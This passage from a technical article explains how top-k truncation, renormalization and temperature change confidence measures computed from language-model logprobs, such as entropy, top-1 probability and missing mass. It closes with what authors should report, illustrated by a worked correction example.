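"Same" in the table means the value doesn't change. In the other cells, the value can change, and so can the ranking of cases unless otherwise noted. The temperature column applies when every case has the same T.

| Summary | Top-k list, raw values | Top-k list, renormalized | Temperature, full vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of a listed token | Same | Same | Same |
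| Log-odds of two listed tokens | Same | Same | Multiplied by 1/T, ranking of cases kept |
| Share of one label out of two, both listed | Same | Same | Changes, ranking of cases kept |
| Top-1 probability | Same | Divided by a | Changes |
| Min-entropy | Same | Lower by log(1/a) | Changes |
| Gap between the top two probabilities | Same | Divided by a | Changes |
| Missing mass | Same | Lost, except for a maximum | Changes |
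| Sum of squared probabilities | Too low by at most ε·p_k | Too high, listed sum multiplied by 1/a² | Changes |
| Shannon entropy | Unknown, but within the interval | Too low by at most ε log V + h(ε) | Changes |

### What to state when reporting confidence

Anyone who publishes a confidence figure should state the number of listed tokens, the temperature, the order of operations, the total probability missing from the list, and whether the values are raw, processed or renormalized. For entropy, readers also need the smallest listed raw probability and the vocabulary size.

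With these details, a reader can correct a renormalized figure. In an earlier example, five possible greetings had a renormalized entropy of 1.10 bits, and the most likely one had a renormalized probability of 76.2%. The list omitted 20.3% of the probability, and the smallest raw probability on it was 0.8%. Multiplying 76.2% by the retained mass of 0.797 gives the raw probability, 60.7%. The tail-bucket entropy is h(0.203) + 0.797 × 1.10, or 1.60 bits. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the full entropy is between 2.5 and 4.8 bits.

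A temperature setting is ambiguous unless the author also states whether it changed the reported probabilities. Moslonka and Garnier write that OpenAI's interface typically computes logprobs at T = 1, as vLLM does by default. Meng and colleagues report a missing mass of up to about 5% with 20 tokens and a temperature of 0.7. That figure is the raw missing mass if the logprobs were computed before temperature was applied, but if they were computed afterward, the raw missing mass was larger, because a temperature of 0.7 moves probability out of the tail.

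The order of operations matters for top-p and min-p, as the earlier three-token example showed. These rules also keep a different number of tokens at each position, so the threshold alone doesn't give k.

When a figure is averaged over a text, a few positions can account for most of the average missing mass, so reporting that average isn't enough. Authors can also report the share of positions where the missing mass exceeds some level, such as 1%, or publish the average entropy interval. They should also save logprobs at full precision, because recalibration can't separate scores that rounding has made equal.
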